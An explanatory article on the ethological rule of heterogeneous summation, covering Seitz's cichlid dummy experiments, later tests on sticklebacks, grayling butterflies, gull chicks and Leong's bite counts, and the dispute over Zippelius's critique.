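# Heterogeneous summation: how innate recognition adds up stimulus features, and why additive scores favour extremes

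## What the summation rule says

Heterogeneous summation is a rule in ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. It concerns instinctive responses that several features of an object can set off, such as a male fish's attack on a rival. According to the rule, each feature affects the response independently of the others, and the effects add up. Alfred Seitz, who worked with ethology's co-founder Konrad Lorenz, proposed the rule in 1940 after showing artificial rivals to cichlid fish, and called it the *Reizsummenregel* ("stimulus-sum rule"). Lorenz's colleague Niko Tinbergen (1948) gave it its English name in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*.

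### Recognition from a few features

Instinctive responses, which an animal gives without having learned them, depend on little of what the animal can perceive. A hen runs to the rescue when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen, but she does not react to a chick she can see struggling under a glass dome. Male grayling butterflies can see colour, but their mating chase does not depend on it, and they chase paper butterflies of every colour with equal energy. Tinbergen at first thought the species was colour-blind, until he found that the same males strongly preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers.

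Ethologists call a feature that counts towards a response a sign stimulus. It is also called a releaser, though Lorenz kept that word for features that evolved as signals. From behaviour, ethologists inferred that an unlearned filter in the nervous system, the innate releasing mechanism, lies between the sign stimuli and the response. Each response has its own mechanism. A female stickleback follows a male to his nest because she sees a red fish, but once she is inside, the trembling of his snout against her body makes her lay, and a glass rod works just as well.

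The standard tool for finding sign stimuli is the dummy, an artificial model whose features the experimenter adds, removes or exaggerates one at a time. A dummy can be as crude as a piece of cardboard or a lump of clay on a stick. The usual difficulty is that the strength of a response depends on the animal's internal state, or readiness, as well as on the stimulus. A female stickleback kept alone for long enough will spawn with no male present. An animal in such a state accepts good and bad dummies alike, so an observer may wrongly conclude that it cannot tell them apart.

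### Why the rule was a surprise

Baerends (1976), in *The Significance of Colour Patterns in Fish*, summarises the early experiments as showing that a dummy's effect depended less on how complete it was, and so how closely it resembled the natural object, than on the summed value of its features. He adds that this was surprising at the time, particularly because this way of identifying objects was not known in humans.

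Tinbergen offered male sticklebacks a dead female with a normal abdomen and a very crude model with the swollen abdomen of a female full of eggs. The males courted the model more intensely, so the swollen abdomen contributed more to the response than all the other features of a female's form combined. They also courted the dead female to some extent, so those other features contributed something too.

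This shows that features have unequal values, but not that the values add. Tinbergen's evidence for addition came from the grayling, whose males respond to dark females that flutter close by. Males seldom chased a white model that sailed through the air without fluttering. Painting the model dark made it more effective, and leaving it white but making it flutter worked equally well. It was as if the response needed "a certain amount" of stimulus, whatever the source. Tinbergen compared this to a reservoir into which all the stimuli pour, where the response depends on the level and not on the mixture. He was careful to call this only an analogy, since nerve cells carry out the actual process.

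### The rule as a formula

Seitz's rule translates into a short expression:

**response = g(w₁·f₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·fₙ(xₙ), readiness)**

Here n is the number of sign stimuli for the response in question, and each x is the physical state of one of them. For the grayling, x₁ could be the darkness of the wings, x₂ the amount of flutter and x₃ the distance from the male. Each f turns such a measurement into an effect on a common scale. The f for darkness rises as the wings get darker, while the f for distance falls as the model moves away. Each w is a weight, which fixes how much a given change in that feature matters to the total. (One could fold w into f and lose nothing. Keeping them apart separates the shape of a feature's effect from its importance.)

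An x can be more complex than brightness. Male sticklebacks attack dummies with a red underside much more than dummies with a red back, so the x here is redness on the underside, which depends on where the red is relative to the rest of the body.

The function g converts the total and readiness into the response the observer records, such as chases, bites per minute, or the share of tests in which a bird responds. It should never fall as the total rises, but it can otherwise have almost any shape. It usually has a threshold, below which there is no visible response, and often a ceiling.

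How readiness combines with the external stimuli is less settled than how the stimuli combine with each other. Tinbergen drew readiness as another block in the same column as the stimuli, so that it adds to them. Work on guppies suggests otherwise. A male guppy's black markings change with his tendency to mate, so Baerends and two colleagues could use them to estimate his readiness before the test. They then suddenly presented him with a female in a glass tube, with larger females acting as stronger stimuli. A very ready male facing a small female could give the same courtship display as a less ready male facing a large one. The curves joining such equivalent pairs were roughly hyperbolas, as they would be if readiness and stimulus multiplied. But Baerends warned against concluding this too quickly, because the shape of the curves depends on how one measures and plots the two variables. The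 formula above therefore includes readiness in g without specifying how it combines with the sum.

Because of the threshold in g, removing a feature can leave the response unchanged even when that feature has a large weight. Leiner tested female sticklebacks under red light, where a male's red belly does not stand out, and found that they still followed males to the nest. He concluded that the red belly had no function, but other experiments showed that it had a large effect. On Tinbergen's reading, the male's zigzag dance and the female's own readiness had already carried the total over the threshold, so the loss of the red made no visible difference. Tinbergen compared Leiner's inference to concluding that gulls have one leg too many because a one-legged herring gull he had watched lived in the wild for several years. To reveal a feature's weight, an experimenter has to weaken the other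 contributions first, for instance by using poor dummies or only moderately ready animals, and then compare the response with and without the feature.

### Three claims in one

The formula combines three claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the others open.

- **Independence.** A feature contributes the same amount to the total whatever the other features are. Darkening the wings adds as much to a fluttering model as to a sailing one.
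- **Substitution.** More of one feature can make up for less of another. Two dummies with the same total release the same response, however different they look.
- **Addition.** The features combine by a sum and not by some other operation.

Substitution is the easiest of the three to demonstrate and also the weakest evidence for the rule. The grayling result shows that one feature can compensate for another, but several rules besides addition would allow this. If the effects of darkness and flutter multiplied, for example, making a white model flutter could still compensate for its lack of darkness.

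Each feature contributes independently to the total inside the brackets, but not necessarily to the response an observer counts. A fish already biting as fast as it can will hardly bite faster when the dummy gains another feature, even if that feature adds its full amount to the total.

### The two-by-two test

The simplest test of whether features add uses two features and four dummies: one with neither feature, one with A, one with B, and one with both. In an invented example, a territorial fish bites the plain dummy 2 times a minute, the dummy with A 8 times and the dummy with B 5 times. The question is how often it will bite the dummy with both.

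If the effects add, A adds 6 bites and B adds 3, so both together give 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. If they multiply, A makes the rate 4 times as high and B makes it 2.5 times as high, so both together give 2 × 4 × 2.5 = 20. If only the stronger feature counts, adding B to A changes nothing and the rate stays at 8. If the fish responds only when both features are present, neither feature has any effect alone. This fish responds to each feature alone, so the fourth rule is already wrong for it, and that rule's row in the table differs from the others before the last column.

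| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Product | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Stronger feature alone | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Only when both are present | 2 | 2 | 2 | more than 2 |

The comparison can be reduced to one number, which is the response to both features minus the responses to A alone and B alone, plus the response to neither. A sum gives 11 − 8 − 5 + 2 = 0. A nonzero value indicates an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The product gives +9, the stronger-feature rule gives −3, and the fourth rule always gives a positive number.

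The test can mislead in several ways. Detecting a product requires a plain dummy that releases at least some response. If the starting rate is zero, multiplying it by anything leaves zero, and a product can then look like a response that requires both features. Thresholds cause a similar confusion. If A adds 4 units, B adds 3, and the animal responds only above 5, neither feature works alone but the pair does, even though the units add. A ceiling can cause the opposite error, making a sum look like the effect of the stronger feature alone. Whether the same results pass the test can also depend on the scale, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

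The common tick illustrates the ambiguity. Lorenz (1937) writes in *The Companion in the Bird's World* that it will bite any object that smells of butyric acid and is about 37 degrees. This description fits a rule that requires both features, but it also fits two additive effects with a threshold too high for either to reach alone. Distinguishing these explanations would require graded measurements, such as whether a stronger smell lets the tick accept a cooler object.

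More than seventy years after Seitz's work, *Describing and understanding behavioral responses to multiple stressors and multiple stimuli* (2016) found no systematic method in use for describing how animals respond to several stimuli together. It started from a conceptual framework by Partan and Marler.

### Different features, and more of the same one

The word "heterogeneous" excludes two other ways of strengthening a stimulus. One is repetition. A female stickleback lays only after a long series of touches from the male's snout, each of which leaves her a little more responsive to the next. Tinbergen calls this successive summation, and he chose the English name of Seitz's rule to distinguish the two. In the formula, repetition changes readiness over time, while heterogeneous summation concerns different features acting at the same moment.

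The other is intensification, such as a redder belly, a bigger egg or a darker wing. A single x grows, and the gain depends only on the shape of its f. If f flattens out, doubling the redness may add almost nothing, while a modest amount of a new feature still adds its full share. If f keeps rising past the range found in nature, an exaggerated dummy can release a stronger response than the real object does, and ethologists call such a dummy a supernormal stimulus. An experiment that varies only one feature therefore reveals that feature's f but cannot test the summation rule.

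### Two meanings of "template"

Lorenz originally called the releasing mechanism the *angeborenes auslösendes Schema*, or "innate releasing schema". According to *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* (Ronacher, 2019), he linked it both with a neural filter that picks out a few relevant stimuli and with a stored template that the nervous system compares with incoming messages. A schema in the first sense is a list of weighted features, while in the second it is a picture of the object, however simplified.

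Tinbergen disliked the word "schema" for its "more or less mystical tinge", and also because it encourages people to speak of an animal's schema of its mate, when the mechanism belongs to a response and not to an object. Herring gulls, for example, sit on wooden eggs of almost any colour but throw red objects out of the nest. Given an egg of the right shape painted bright red, a gull repeatedly began to sit down and then broke off to peck at it. A single schema of an egg cannot explain this behaviour, but a separate short list of features for each response can, with shape prompting the gull to sit and red prompting it to peck.

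Still, the contrast between list and picture is less sharp than it looks. Suppose an animal did store a picture, with a natural value for every feature, and responded less the further an object departed from it. If the departures count feature by feature, say as weighted squared differences, the total mismatch is itself a sum and fits the formula exactly, with each f peaking at the natural value. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* therefore counts the ethologists' stimulus summation among the theories in which responding depends on similarity between stimuli. Additive effects alone don't rule out a stored picture. An f that keeps rising beyond the natural value would count against one, as would a dummy that works as well with its parts in the wrong places as in the right ones. The second test needs care, because a list entry can specify a place, as the stickleback's red underside does, and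 a list that specified the place of every part would be hard to tell from a picture.

A single response can also depend on more than one list of features. Pied flycatchers mob both owls and shrikes, harassing them with calls and close approaches. Curio (1975), in *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher*, concluded that at least two separate perceptual channels lead to mobbing, one for each kind of predator. Part of his evidence was that owl features and shrike features do not combine effectively. For this bird, the formula therefore needs a separate total for each kind of predator, rather than one sum over every feature that can release mobbing.

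## Early dummy experiments behind the rule

Alfred Seitz found the summation rule while looking for a constant relation between the strength of a stimulus and the strength of the response. He worked with a small cichlid whose females carry their eggs in the mouth, which he misidentified as *Astatotilapia strigigena*. Lorenz later placed the fish in the genus *Haplochromis*, close to *H. multicolor* but distinct from it. He could not identify it further because it had died out in hobbyists' tanks during the Second World War. Until someone identifies it, nobody can repeat Seitz's tests on the same species.

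### A ladder of fighting movements

A male that meets a rival raises his fins, takes on his breeding colours and approaches. He then turns his flank to the other fish and lowers a deep black membrane beneath his gills, which makes his head look much bigger in profile. In the tail beat that follows, he bends his whole body at once and drives a wave of water at the rival. If his excitement keeps rising, he turns head-on and spreads his gill covers. The two males fight briefly mouth to mouth, then circle fast as each tries to ram the other's flank, and they soon lose scales.

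The steps follow a strict order, so Seitz could measure how strongly a fish responded by the step it reached. He and Lorenz at first thought the steps were separate behaviours. They came to treat them as one scale partly because the sequence was so predictable. When Seitz showed fights to students in Königsberg, he announced each movement at least a second before the fish made it. The fish's readiness for the different steps also rose and fell together.

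A ladder like this ranks responses but does not measure the distances between them. A tail beat counts as a stronger response than a broadside display, but the method cannot show how much stronger. This is a problem for a summation rule, because adding the effects of features eventually requires units.

### Building a rival out of plasticine

Seitz offered his dummies to males that had grown up normally, among their own kind. Likeness to a real rival, as a person would judge it, turned out not to matter, which neither he nor Lorenz had expected. A plain, colourless block of plasticine on a thin glass rod had a strong effect once Seitz twirled the rod between his fingers, because the twirling imitated a tail beat. He worked upwards from there, adding features and noting which of them made the dummy more effective. The outline of the body hardly counted. These features did:

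- an eye with the species' black bar across it
- spread fins, edged with red above and black below
- a blue sheen on the flanks
- a tall, flat side turned towards the fish
- the tail beat
- a ramming blow, which Seitz imitated by touching the fish with a thin glass rod

All of these features strengthened the same response, though by very different amounts. Seitz concluded that each feature's effect stayed the same in whatever combination he presented it, and that a dummy's total effect was the sum of its features' effects. Lorenz thought that later measurements by Walter Heiligenberg and C. Y. Leong, who used quite different methods, fully confirmed this.

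Tinbergen summarised the finding more loosely, saying that the intensity of the fish's reaction depended on how many sign stimuli Seitz presented and not on which ones. Taken literally, that would give every feature the same weight, and one could predict a response by counting features. Lorenz's version, in which features have unequal effects that stay constant across combinations, matches the formula with its separate weights. It is also much harder to establish, because showing that the eye-bar adds the same amount to a grey block as to a blue one requires knowing how much it adds in each case, and ranking the fish's movements does not provide those amounts.

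### Double quantification

Seitz's first results disappointed him because the fish responded more weakly the second time they saw a dummy. Almost without meaning to, an experimenter then tries to stir the fish up again, for instance by moving the dummy, and the stronger reaction returns for one more trial. In one typical sequence, a male responded to a dull grey block by placing himself alongside it and beating his tail. When shown the same block again, he placed himself alongside it but did not beat his tail. A shiny blue block then brought back the tail beat. By adding feature after feature, Seitz could keep the response at the same level for several trials while the fish's readiness to respond fell.

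Seitz realised that a fish's reaction depended on both its own readiness and the strength of the dummy. A very ready fish facing a weak dummy could make the same movement as a tired fish facing a strong one. To separate the two factors, he used a method that ethologists call double quantification. He showed the dummy, recorded the step the fish reached, and immediately afterwards presented the strongest stimulus he had, a live male ready to fight. Since that stimulus was always roughly the same, differences in the reaction to it reflected differences in readiness. Seitz could then compare dummies while allowing for the state of the fish.

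The idea is simple and good, but the second reading is biased. It measures the readiness left after the dummy is presented, and a dummy that provokes a vigorous fight uses up more readiness than one the fish ignores. Males tested with effective dummies will therefore tend to seem less ready than they were at the start. The live rival may also be too strong a stimulus, if it draws the strongest response from both moderately ready and very ready males.

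Heinz Prechtl found a further difficulty in 1949 when he studied how young chaffinches gape for food. The chicks gape in response to a shake of the nest rim, a high peeping tone, the sight of a parent (or a keeper's hand) coming from above, or a light tap on the head or back. Several of these stimuli together worked better than one alone, as the summation rule predicts. But when Prechtl used one stimulus until the chicks stopped responding, a different one still worked. He got the longest runs of gaping by switching stimuli before the chicks stopped responding to the current one. Lorenz compared the effect to a well-planned sequence of courses at dinner.

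So fatigue can be specific to the stimulus as well as to the response. Ludwig Franzisket separated the two in frogs that still wiped irritants off their skin after he had cut through their hindbrain. When he touched one patch of skin every ten seconds, the wiping faded after 50 to 80 movements. Half an hour's rest, or touching another patch, restored much of it. But a long series of touches on the back also reduced the wiping he could then get from the flank, so the response itself also fatigued. After ten days' rest, the frogs kept up their usual rate through three series of a hundred touches, as long as he changed the place each time.

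The tail beat may have returned with Seitz's blue block because blue added its share to the total, as he thought, or because the fish had grown used to grey and the blue block was new. Lorenz judged that this kind of fatigue was too slight in Seitz's fish to cause serious error, and admitted some relief that he and Seitz had not known about it at the time. A cleaner test would show half the fish the blue block first and the other half the grey one first.

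### The male that courted a ball

The rule is about unlearned recognition, but Seitz's males had lived with other fish all their lives, so his next experiment examined what they might have learned. He had released fighting with crude dummies, but he failed to release courtship in the same way. He made better and better imitations of a female, eventually casting them in transparent paraffin from a preserved specimen and adding clear celluloid fins and a silvery coat of aluminium dust. Hung in the tank on a thread, these dummies would have fooled many human visitors, but the males would not court them, even when long deprivation had made the males easy to arouse.

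Seitz inferred that males learn what a female looks like. Lorenz doubted it and did nothing to encourage the obvious test of rearing males that had never seen another fish. This is hard with a mouthbrooder, because the eggs develop in the mother's mouth, where the water she breathes tumbles them about. Seitz built an apparatus that kept the eggs tumbling on an upward jet of water, and he raised five males to maturity.

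Lorenz was present at the first trial. Seitz began with a grey plasticine ball on a thin glass rod, the simplest object he could think of, so that the fish would not learn the peculiarities of an elaborate dummy. As the ball approached, the male, which had never seen anything move in its tank, lost its camouflage stripes, turned a shining blue, raised its fins and presented its flank. A moment later it was courting the ball at full intensity.

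Lorenz wrote this down decades later. His account differs in detail from Tinbergen's, which was written within eight years of Seitz's paper and mentions one isolated male and a silvery ball, but the two agree on the main result. Tinbergen adds that the isolated male fought in response to exactly the same stimuli as normal males, which counts against the suspicion that lifelong isolation had made the fish ready to respond to anything.

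Normal males still fought crude dummies but no longer courted them, so experience had narrowed the courtship response and left the fighting response much the same. Lorenz thought that a male inherits only a short description of how a female behaves: she is about his size, comes slowly towards him, stands her ground while he displays, and then follows him slowly to the nest pit. He thought the male has to learn which animals belong to his own species before he can apply this description. Another advantage of the ball over a model fish was that it had no flat side. A tall flat surface is a signal to fight, so a flat dummy could never get a male through the circling that forms part of courtship.

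Before Seitz reared these males, Lorenz had already published a rule of thumb for telling innate recognition from learned, based largely on watching birds. The rule was that an animal that responds to a crude dummy is using an innate mechanism, while one that responds only to a near-perfect copy is probably recognising a whole pattern that it has learned. The paraffin females are not quite a fair test of the rule, because they hung from a thread and could not approach or follow. The stronger evidence is that experienced males had also refused the crude dummies. If the rule is right, summation describes the unlearned part of recognition, and we should not expect it to hold for an adult animal that has had time to learn.

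### What nestlings take for a head

Tinbergen and D. J. Kuenen used young thrushes and blackbirds to compare the influence of different features without measuring the strength of a response. While they are still blind, the nestlings gape when something jars the nest. From about ten days old, they also gape at things they see. Almost any object triggered gaping if it was at least 3 mm across, moved, and was above the nestling's eye level. When the experimenters lowered the same object below eye level, the birds looked at it but did not gape.

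Other features decide where the gaping points. Nestlings aim at the parent's head, and Tinbergen and Kuenen worked out what counts as a head by giving them a choice:

| The nestling sees | It gapes at |
|---|---|
| Two rods at the same height, one slightly nearer | the nearer |
| Two equal discs at the same distance, one higher | the higher |
| Two discs at the same height, one smaller | the smaller |

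A notch in the outline on each side, where a neck would be, also helps to mark off a head. Tinbergen then tested the features against each other. He turned a dummy made of a small disc attached to a large one, so that the small disc moved down the large one's edge. The nestlings followed the small disc down to a certain point, then gaped at the top edge of the large disc instead, because its height now outweighed the other disc's smallness. Height outweighed nearness in the same way. When Ilse Prechtl, in unpublished work, made the small disc nearer as well, the nestlings followed it much further down than they did for either feature alone. They followed a head marked only by notches just a short way down.

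The design has an advantage over Seitz's. Both discs face the same nestling at the same moment, so its hunger cannot favour one over the other, and the experimenter needs only to see where it points. The method could even test addition. Suppose, with invented figures, that smallness alone holds the gaping until the head has dropped 1 cm below the top of the body, and nearness alone holds it until the head has dropped 2 cm. If each extra centimetre of height counts equally, an additive rule predicts that a head both small and near will hold the gaping until it has dropped 3 cm. If only the stronger feature counted, the limit would stay at 2 cm. Prechtl's result rules out a rule in which only the stronger feature counts, but "much further" gives no exact distance, so the result would also fit a rule in which the two features strengthen each other.

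The nestlings responded to the size of the head relative to the body. On a body 4 cm across, a 1 cm head drew more gaping than a 3 cm head, but on an 8 cm body, the 3 cm head drew more. The ratio of head to body is a configurational feature that neither disc has by itself. The summation rule can include this ratio as one of its x values, but it cannot explain how the bird arrives at the ratio.

### Counting chases by grayling males

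Seitz recorded how far a single fish progressed through a series of responses. In the grayling experiments that Tinbergen published with three colleagues in 1942, the experimenters instead counted how often male butterflies took off in pursuit of paper models. Tinbergen reports that males pursued a model more often when it was darker, fluttered more or was nearer, and that strength in one of these features could make up for weakness in the others.

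A count of chases suits arithmetic better than a ranked scale because twenty chases are twice as many as ten. Counting over many encounters also averages out some of the variation in readiness that Seitz had to estimate separately. But each chase shows only that the combined stimulus crossed a threshold, and the share of males that give chase cannot exceed 100%, so equal increases in the stimulus need not produce equal increases in the count.

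### Gull chicks and the red patch

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch near the tip of their parent's yellow bill, and the parent then feeds them. Friedrich Goethe tested the patch in 1937 with two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks he had taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two that had hatched in an incubator pecked 115 times at the first head and 32 times at the second. Chicks also pecked at cherries and at red rubber soles. Tinbergen thought Goethe had proved the effect of the patch, but he wanted to test other colours and other positions on the bill.

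Tinbergen made these tests himself, and they became some of the best-known experiments in the study of behaviour. In the original figures, which he published in a Dutch journal in 1948, the chicks pecked most at a model with a black patch, although textbooks often cite the tests as proof that chicks prefer a red one. Tinbergen attributed the result to a fault in the procedure. He had presented the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and he believed the chicks had lost interest in it. In later publications he adjusted the figures, and eventually he described an experiment with equal presentations that he had never carried out. Machteld (2013) reproduces the abstract of a historical article on the affair, which traces how successive accounts departed from the data and raises the possibility of expectancy bias, in which a researcher's expectations influence the result.

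More than sixty years after Goethe's tests, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the original models. In the first experiment, they presented the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, and red did not rank first. In the second, they presented all the models equally often, and red ranked first while the order of the others stayed the same. They also confirmed that this happened because the chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately when they saw it more often. Tinbergen's guess was right and his corrected figures were fairly close, but he should not have presented them as experimental results.

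The schedule of a test can easily change a feature's apparent weight. Red seemed to matter less than black only because the chicks had seen more of it. This is Prechtl's stimulus-specific fatigue in another species, and it would distort any sum of weights taken from tests that show some dummies more often than others.

Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, showed that the chicks' preference among colours changes with brightness. An experimenter therefore cannot assign redness a single effect to add to the effects of other features unless brightness is fixed.

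Other researchers used the method on related birds. Collias and Collias asked whether the red bill of Franklin's gull helps stimulate feeding in its chicks. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, compared cardboard heads whose bills were pointed, rounded, short, or long and thin. He included the long, thin bill because Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck had found in 1950 that this shape drew more pecks from herring gull chicks than a normal bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck got an even stronger reaction from a thin red rod with three white bands at the end, which chicks pecked more often than a parent's bill. The rod differs from a bill in shape, colour and pattern all at once, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

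### Weaknesses of the designs

In most of these experiments, a person who knew what to expect moved the dummy by hand. Seitz twirled a rod to make his block beat its tail, and movement was one of his most effective features. If he twirled more briskly when he expected a dummy to work, it would have worked better. Lorenz openly described the habit of coaxing a flagging fish by moving the model, the kind of habit that later experimenters learned to prevent.

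The experiments used few animals. Goethe's 239 pecks came from four chicks in two pairs, so one chick with a strong preference could account for much of the difference within its pair. The two pairs did agree, with about two and a half pecks at red for every peck at the plain bill in one and three and a half in the other. The early reports rely on contrasts of this size and use little statistical analysis. That is tolerable for testing whether a feature matters at all, but it is a more serious failing for testing whether two effects add exactly, because that depends on small differences between predicted and observed responses.

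Tinbergen's stickleback experiments were better planned. He placed models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and with pauses between them, and found that males attacked the red-bellied ones much more intensely. He also showed red and neutral models in two postures, swimming normally and standing head down as a threatening male does, which gave him the two-by-two layout that a test of addition requires. The threatening posture made both kinds of model more effective. Tinbergen reported the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is impossible to tell whether posture added the same amount in each case.

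### The dispute over Zippelius's book

Hanna-Maria Zippelius, a Bonn zoologist who had worked with Lorenz's institute, attacked this whole body of work in her 1992 book *Die vermessene Theorie*. The title is a pun, since *vermessen* means both "measured" and "presumptuous". According to the publisher's description on Akademibokhandeln's website, she had analysed and repeated all the important experiments and found that Lorenz's theory rested on an inadequate basis. The book includes a chapter on double quantification and a case study of guppy courtship, the behaviour that Baerends and his colleagues had used to relate readiness to stimulus strength.

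Zippelius's doubts began with her fieldwork on herring gulls, which she started on the island of Langeoog in 1980, according to Wikipedia's *Hanna-Maria Zippelius*. Several hundred tests with eggs gave no sign that the birds preferred larger ones. Her group also concluded that gull chicks have no innate knowledge of their parents, but peck hard at any conspicuous object close to them and learn who brings the food. She also rejected the claim that a red belly is what makes male sticklebacks fight.

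Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a former student of Lorenz's, replied that the stickleback tests had failed because the males were in a neutral tank instead of their own territories. The objection has some force because, by Tinbergen's own account, a male attacks a red fish when on his territory and flees from it elsewhere, so a male in strange surroundings is a poor test subject for aggression. But according to Wikipedia, later independent repeats also found that males' fighting depends on several influences in their surroundings, and Tinbergen's biographer Hans Kruuk judged vital details of the stickleback story to be wrong. Researchers now see the red belly mainly as a signal to females, who can judge a male's health by it. Red may still contribute to fighting, but how much seems to vary with the setting, and Seitz's rule allows for that only if the setting acts through readiness.

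The argument turned bitter, and some classical ethologists accused Zippelius's group of falsifying the data it criticised. A reading list in the University of Vienna's *Publications about Konrad Lorenz* still includes a warning that her "debatable and unclean methodology" makes the critique doubtful, but gives no details. Zippelius died in 1994, and by then most younger biologists had moved on to other questions.

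The two sides are easiest to reconcile in the case of gull chicks. The replication by ten Cate and colleagues shows that chicks prefer some patch colours to others, and prefer red most when the test is fair. Zippelius could still be right that they do not recognise their parents. A chick that pecks at cherries and rubber soles prefers certain features, but it may need some experience of being fed before it connects them with a gull.

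## Experiments that measured the sum

Testing whether effects add requires a response that can be measured in units, which the steps of a cichlid fight cannot. In 1969, C. Y. Leong measured bites per minute instead. Leong worked at Seewiesen, Lorenz's institute in Bavaria, on a problem suggested by Walter Heiligenberg, who also guided the whole investigation. Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, names Leong and Heiligenberg as having confirmed Seitz's rule, but their work was one line of research rather than two independent checks.

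### Fifteen dummies and a count of bites

Leong studied *Haplochromis burtoni*, now called *Astatotilapia burtoni*, a mouthbrooder related to the one Seitz had used. A male with a territory is blue or yellow, with black stripes across his forehead, a black bar running forward and down from the eye, and an orange-red patch above the pectoral fin. According to Whitaker and colleagues (2021), these colours change with a male's social status, and a dominant male occasionally switches between blue and yellow.

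Leong showed territorial males 15 dummies with various combinations of a male's shape and colours, and measured how the males' rate of biting changed. The eye-bar made them bite more, and the orange patch made them bite less. No other marking made a detectable difference.

| Markings on the dummy | Change in bites per minute |
|---|---|
| Eye-bar without the patch | +2.79 |
| Patch without the eye-bar | −1.77 |
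| Both, as measured | +1.08 |
| Both, if the effects add exactly | +1.02 |

The measured value is 0.06 higher than the sum, which amounts to one extra bite in about 17 minutes.

The males were probably biting small fish rather than the dummies. Heiligenberg and Kramer (1972), in *Aggressiveness as a function of external stimulation*, measured a male's "attack readiness" by how often he attacked small blinded fish, and Leong used the same term for what the bites measured. The figure for the patch fits this setup, because a male already biting small fish can bite them less when a patch comes into view. The setup also improves on Seitz's because the target stays the same whichever dummy is shown, so any change in biting must come from a change in the male.

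Leong's result differs slightly from Seitz's, however. Seitz's dummies released fighting movements aimed at the dummies themselves, while Leong's seem to have raised or lowered a male's general tendency to attack. In the formula, this is a change in readiness. Lorenz could still count the result as confirmation because he thought the stimuli that build up a response are closely related to those that release it. If he was wrong, Leong's experiment shows addition in a neighbouring process but adds no support for Seitz's finding.

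Dummies can also have effects that outlast the test. Heiligenberg and Kramer found that a male's attack rate fell very low after several weeks away from adults of his own species, and that repeatedly showing him dummies of a territorial male over 10 days restored it. The increase then faded with a half-time of 7 days. A male that has seen many dummies with eye-bars may therefore start the next test more aggressive than he started the first. Comparing his biting before and after each dummy removes much of this problem, but not all if a highly aroused male also reacts more strongly to the same bar.

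Leong found far fewer effective features than Seitz. Seitz had found that coloured fins and a blue sheen on the flanks strengthened fighting, but in Leong's experiment the colours of the body and fins had no detectable effect. The two used different species and different measures, so neither result refutes the other. Because so few features had an effect, Leong could test the sum on only one pair.

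The patch is unusual among sign stimuli because its weight is negative. A territorial male has both the bar, which provokes his neighbours, and the patch, which calms them. Together they raise the rate by only about two-fifths as much as the bar would alone. Leong suggested that the markings keep aggression within limits in a colony where many males hold adjacent territories, and that the bright markings of other cichlids may work similarly.

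### What one combination can establish

The two-by-two test needs a fourth value, the change produced by a dummy with neither marking. This should be close to zero, since Leong found no effect of any other colouring. If it is zero, the interaction is 1.08 − 2.79 + 1.77 + 0 = 0.06, compared with 0 for a perfect sum.

How impressive this is depends on how precisely Leong measured the three averages, and the published summary gives no margins of error. If, for illustration, each average had a standard error of 0.5 bites per minute, the standard error of the interaction would be √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87. The data would then be compatible with a true interaction anywhere between roughly −1.6 and +1.8, and agreement to within 0.06 would be partly luck. The only statistics text Leong cited was Sidney Siegel's handbook of nonparametric methods. These methods are good at showing that a marking has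 some effect, but a test of addition also requires an estimate of how large an interaction the data allow.

The result can still be compared with what other rules predict. If the male averaged the two effects, the change would be +0.51 bites per minute. If only the stronger marking counted, it would be +2.79. If the effects multiplied, the change would depend on the male's starting rate. At a starting rate of b bites per minute, the bar would multiply the rate by (b + 2.79)/b and the patch by (b − 1.77)/b, so together they would change it by 1.02 − 4.94/b.

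| Rule | Predicted change with both markings |
|---|---|
| Sum | +1.02 |
| Average | +0.51 |
| Stronger marking alone | +2.79 |
| Product, starting from 5 bites a minute | +0.03 |
| Product, starting from 20 bites a minute | +0.77 |

The measured +1.08 is closest to the sum. The stronger-marking rule predicts +2.79, and only very poor measurements could explain a gap that large. Ruling out the average would take a margin of error well below half a bite per minute. The product is the hardest to exclude because its prediction approaches the sum as the starting rate rises, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a male that bites often.

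Because the markings have opposite effects on biting, their combined effect lies between their separate effects. A ceiling on how fast a fish can bite is therefore less of a concern than in experiments that combine attractive features. But this also makes the test of additivity easier to pass. Over a range of a few bites per minute, almost any smooth relation between the total and the response is nearly a straight line, so effects that add in the underlying total will also seem to add in the biting rate.

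Leong's experiment used a full bar and a full patch, so it cannot show whether half a bar would balance a smaller patch, as substitution requires, or whether the effects would still add up with a third effective feature. Heiligenberg, Kramer and Schulz (1972) later combined the bar with a head-down posture in *The angular orientation of the black eye-bar in Haplochromis burtoni*, and a sum and a product both fitted the results. Leong's result is good evidence that these two markings do not interact strongly, but it is not the full confirmation that Lorenz saw in it.

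### Two eggs on the rim of a nest

Herring gulls made it possible to test more features and combinations. A gull that finds an egg on the rim of its nest rolls it back in with its bill. If it finds two, it has to take one first. As in the nestling tests with two discs, the animal's readiness to respond cannot bias the choice.

Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté*, traces research on the herring gull from Tinbergen's group at Leiden, who studied it between 1935 and 1949, to a group at Groningen under Gerard Baerends and Rudi Drent. The Groningen group studied the gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, mainly by giving them choices between pairs of artificial eggs. Baerends and his students painted about two hundred dummy eggs in different patterns and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. They also made glass eggs, square eggs and giant eggs.

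In 1973, Baerends and Jaap Kruijt described a method that uses egg size as a common scale for measuring the effects of an egg's other features. Many gulls favour one side of the nest whatever lies there, so simply counting their choices would be misleading. But a large enough egg on the other side overcomes this preference, so the experimenters could express the strength of the preference as a difference in size. They could measure the effects of colour, speckling and shape in the same way. The method resembles titration in chemistry, where one adds a measured amount of a substance until it balances another.

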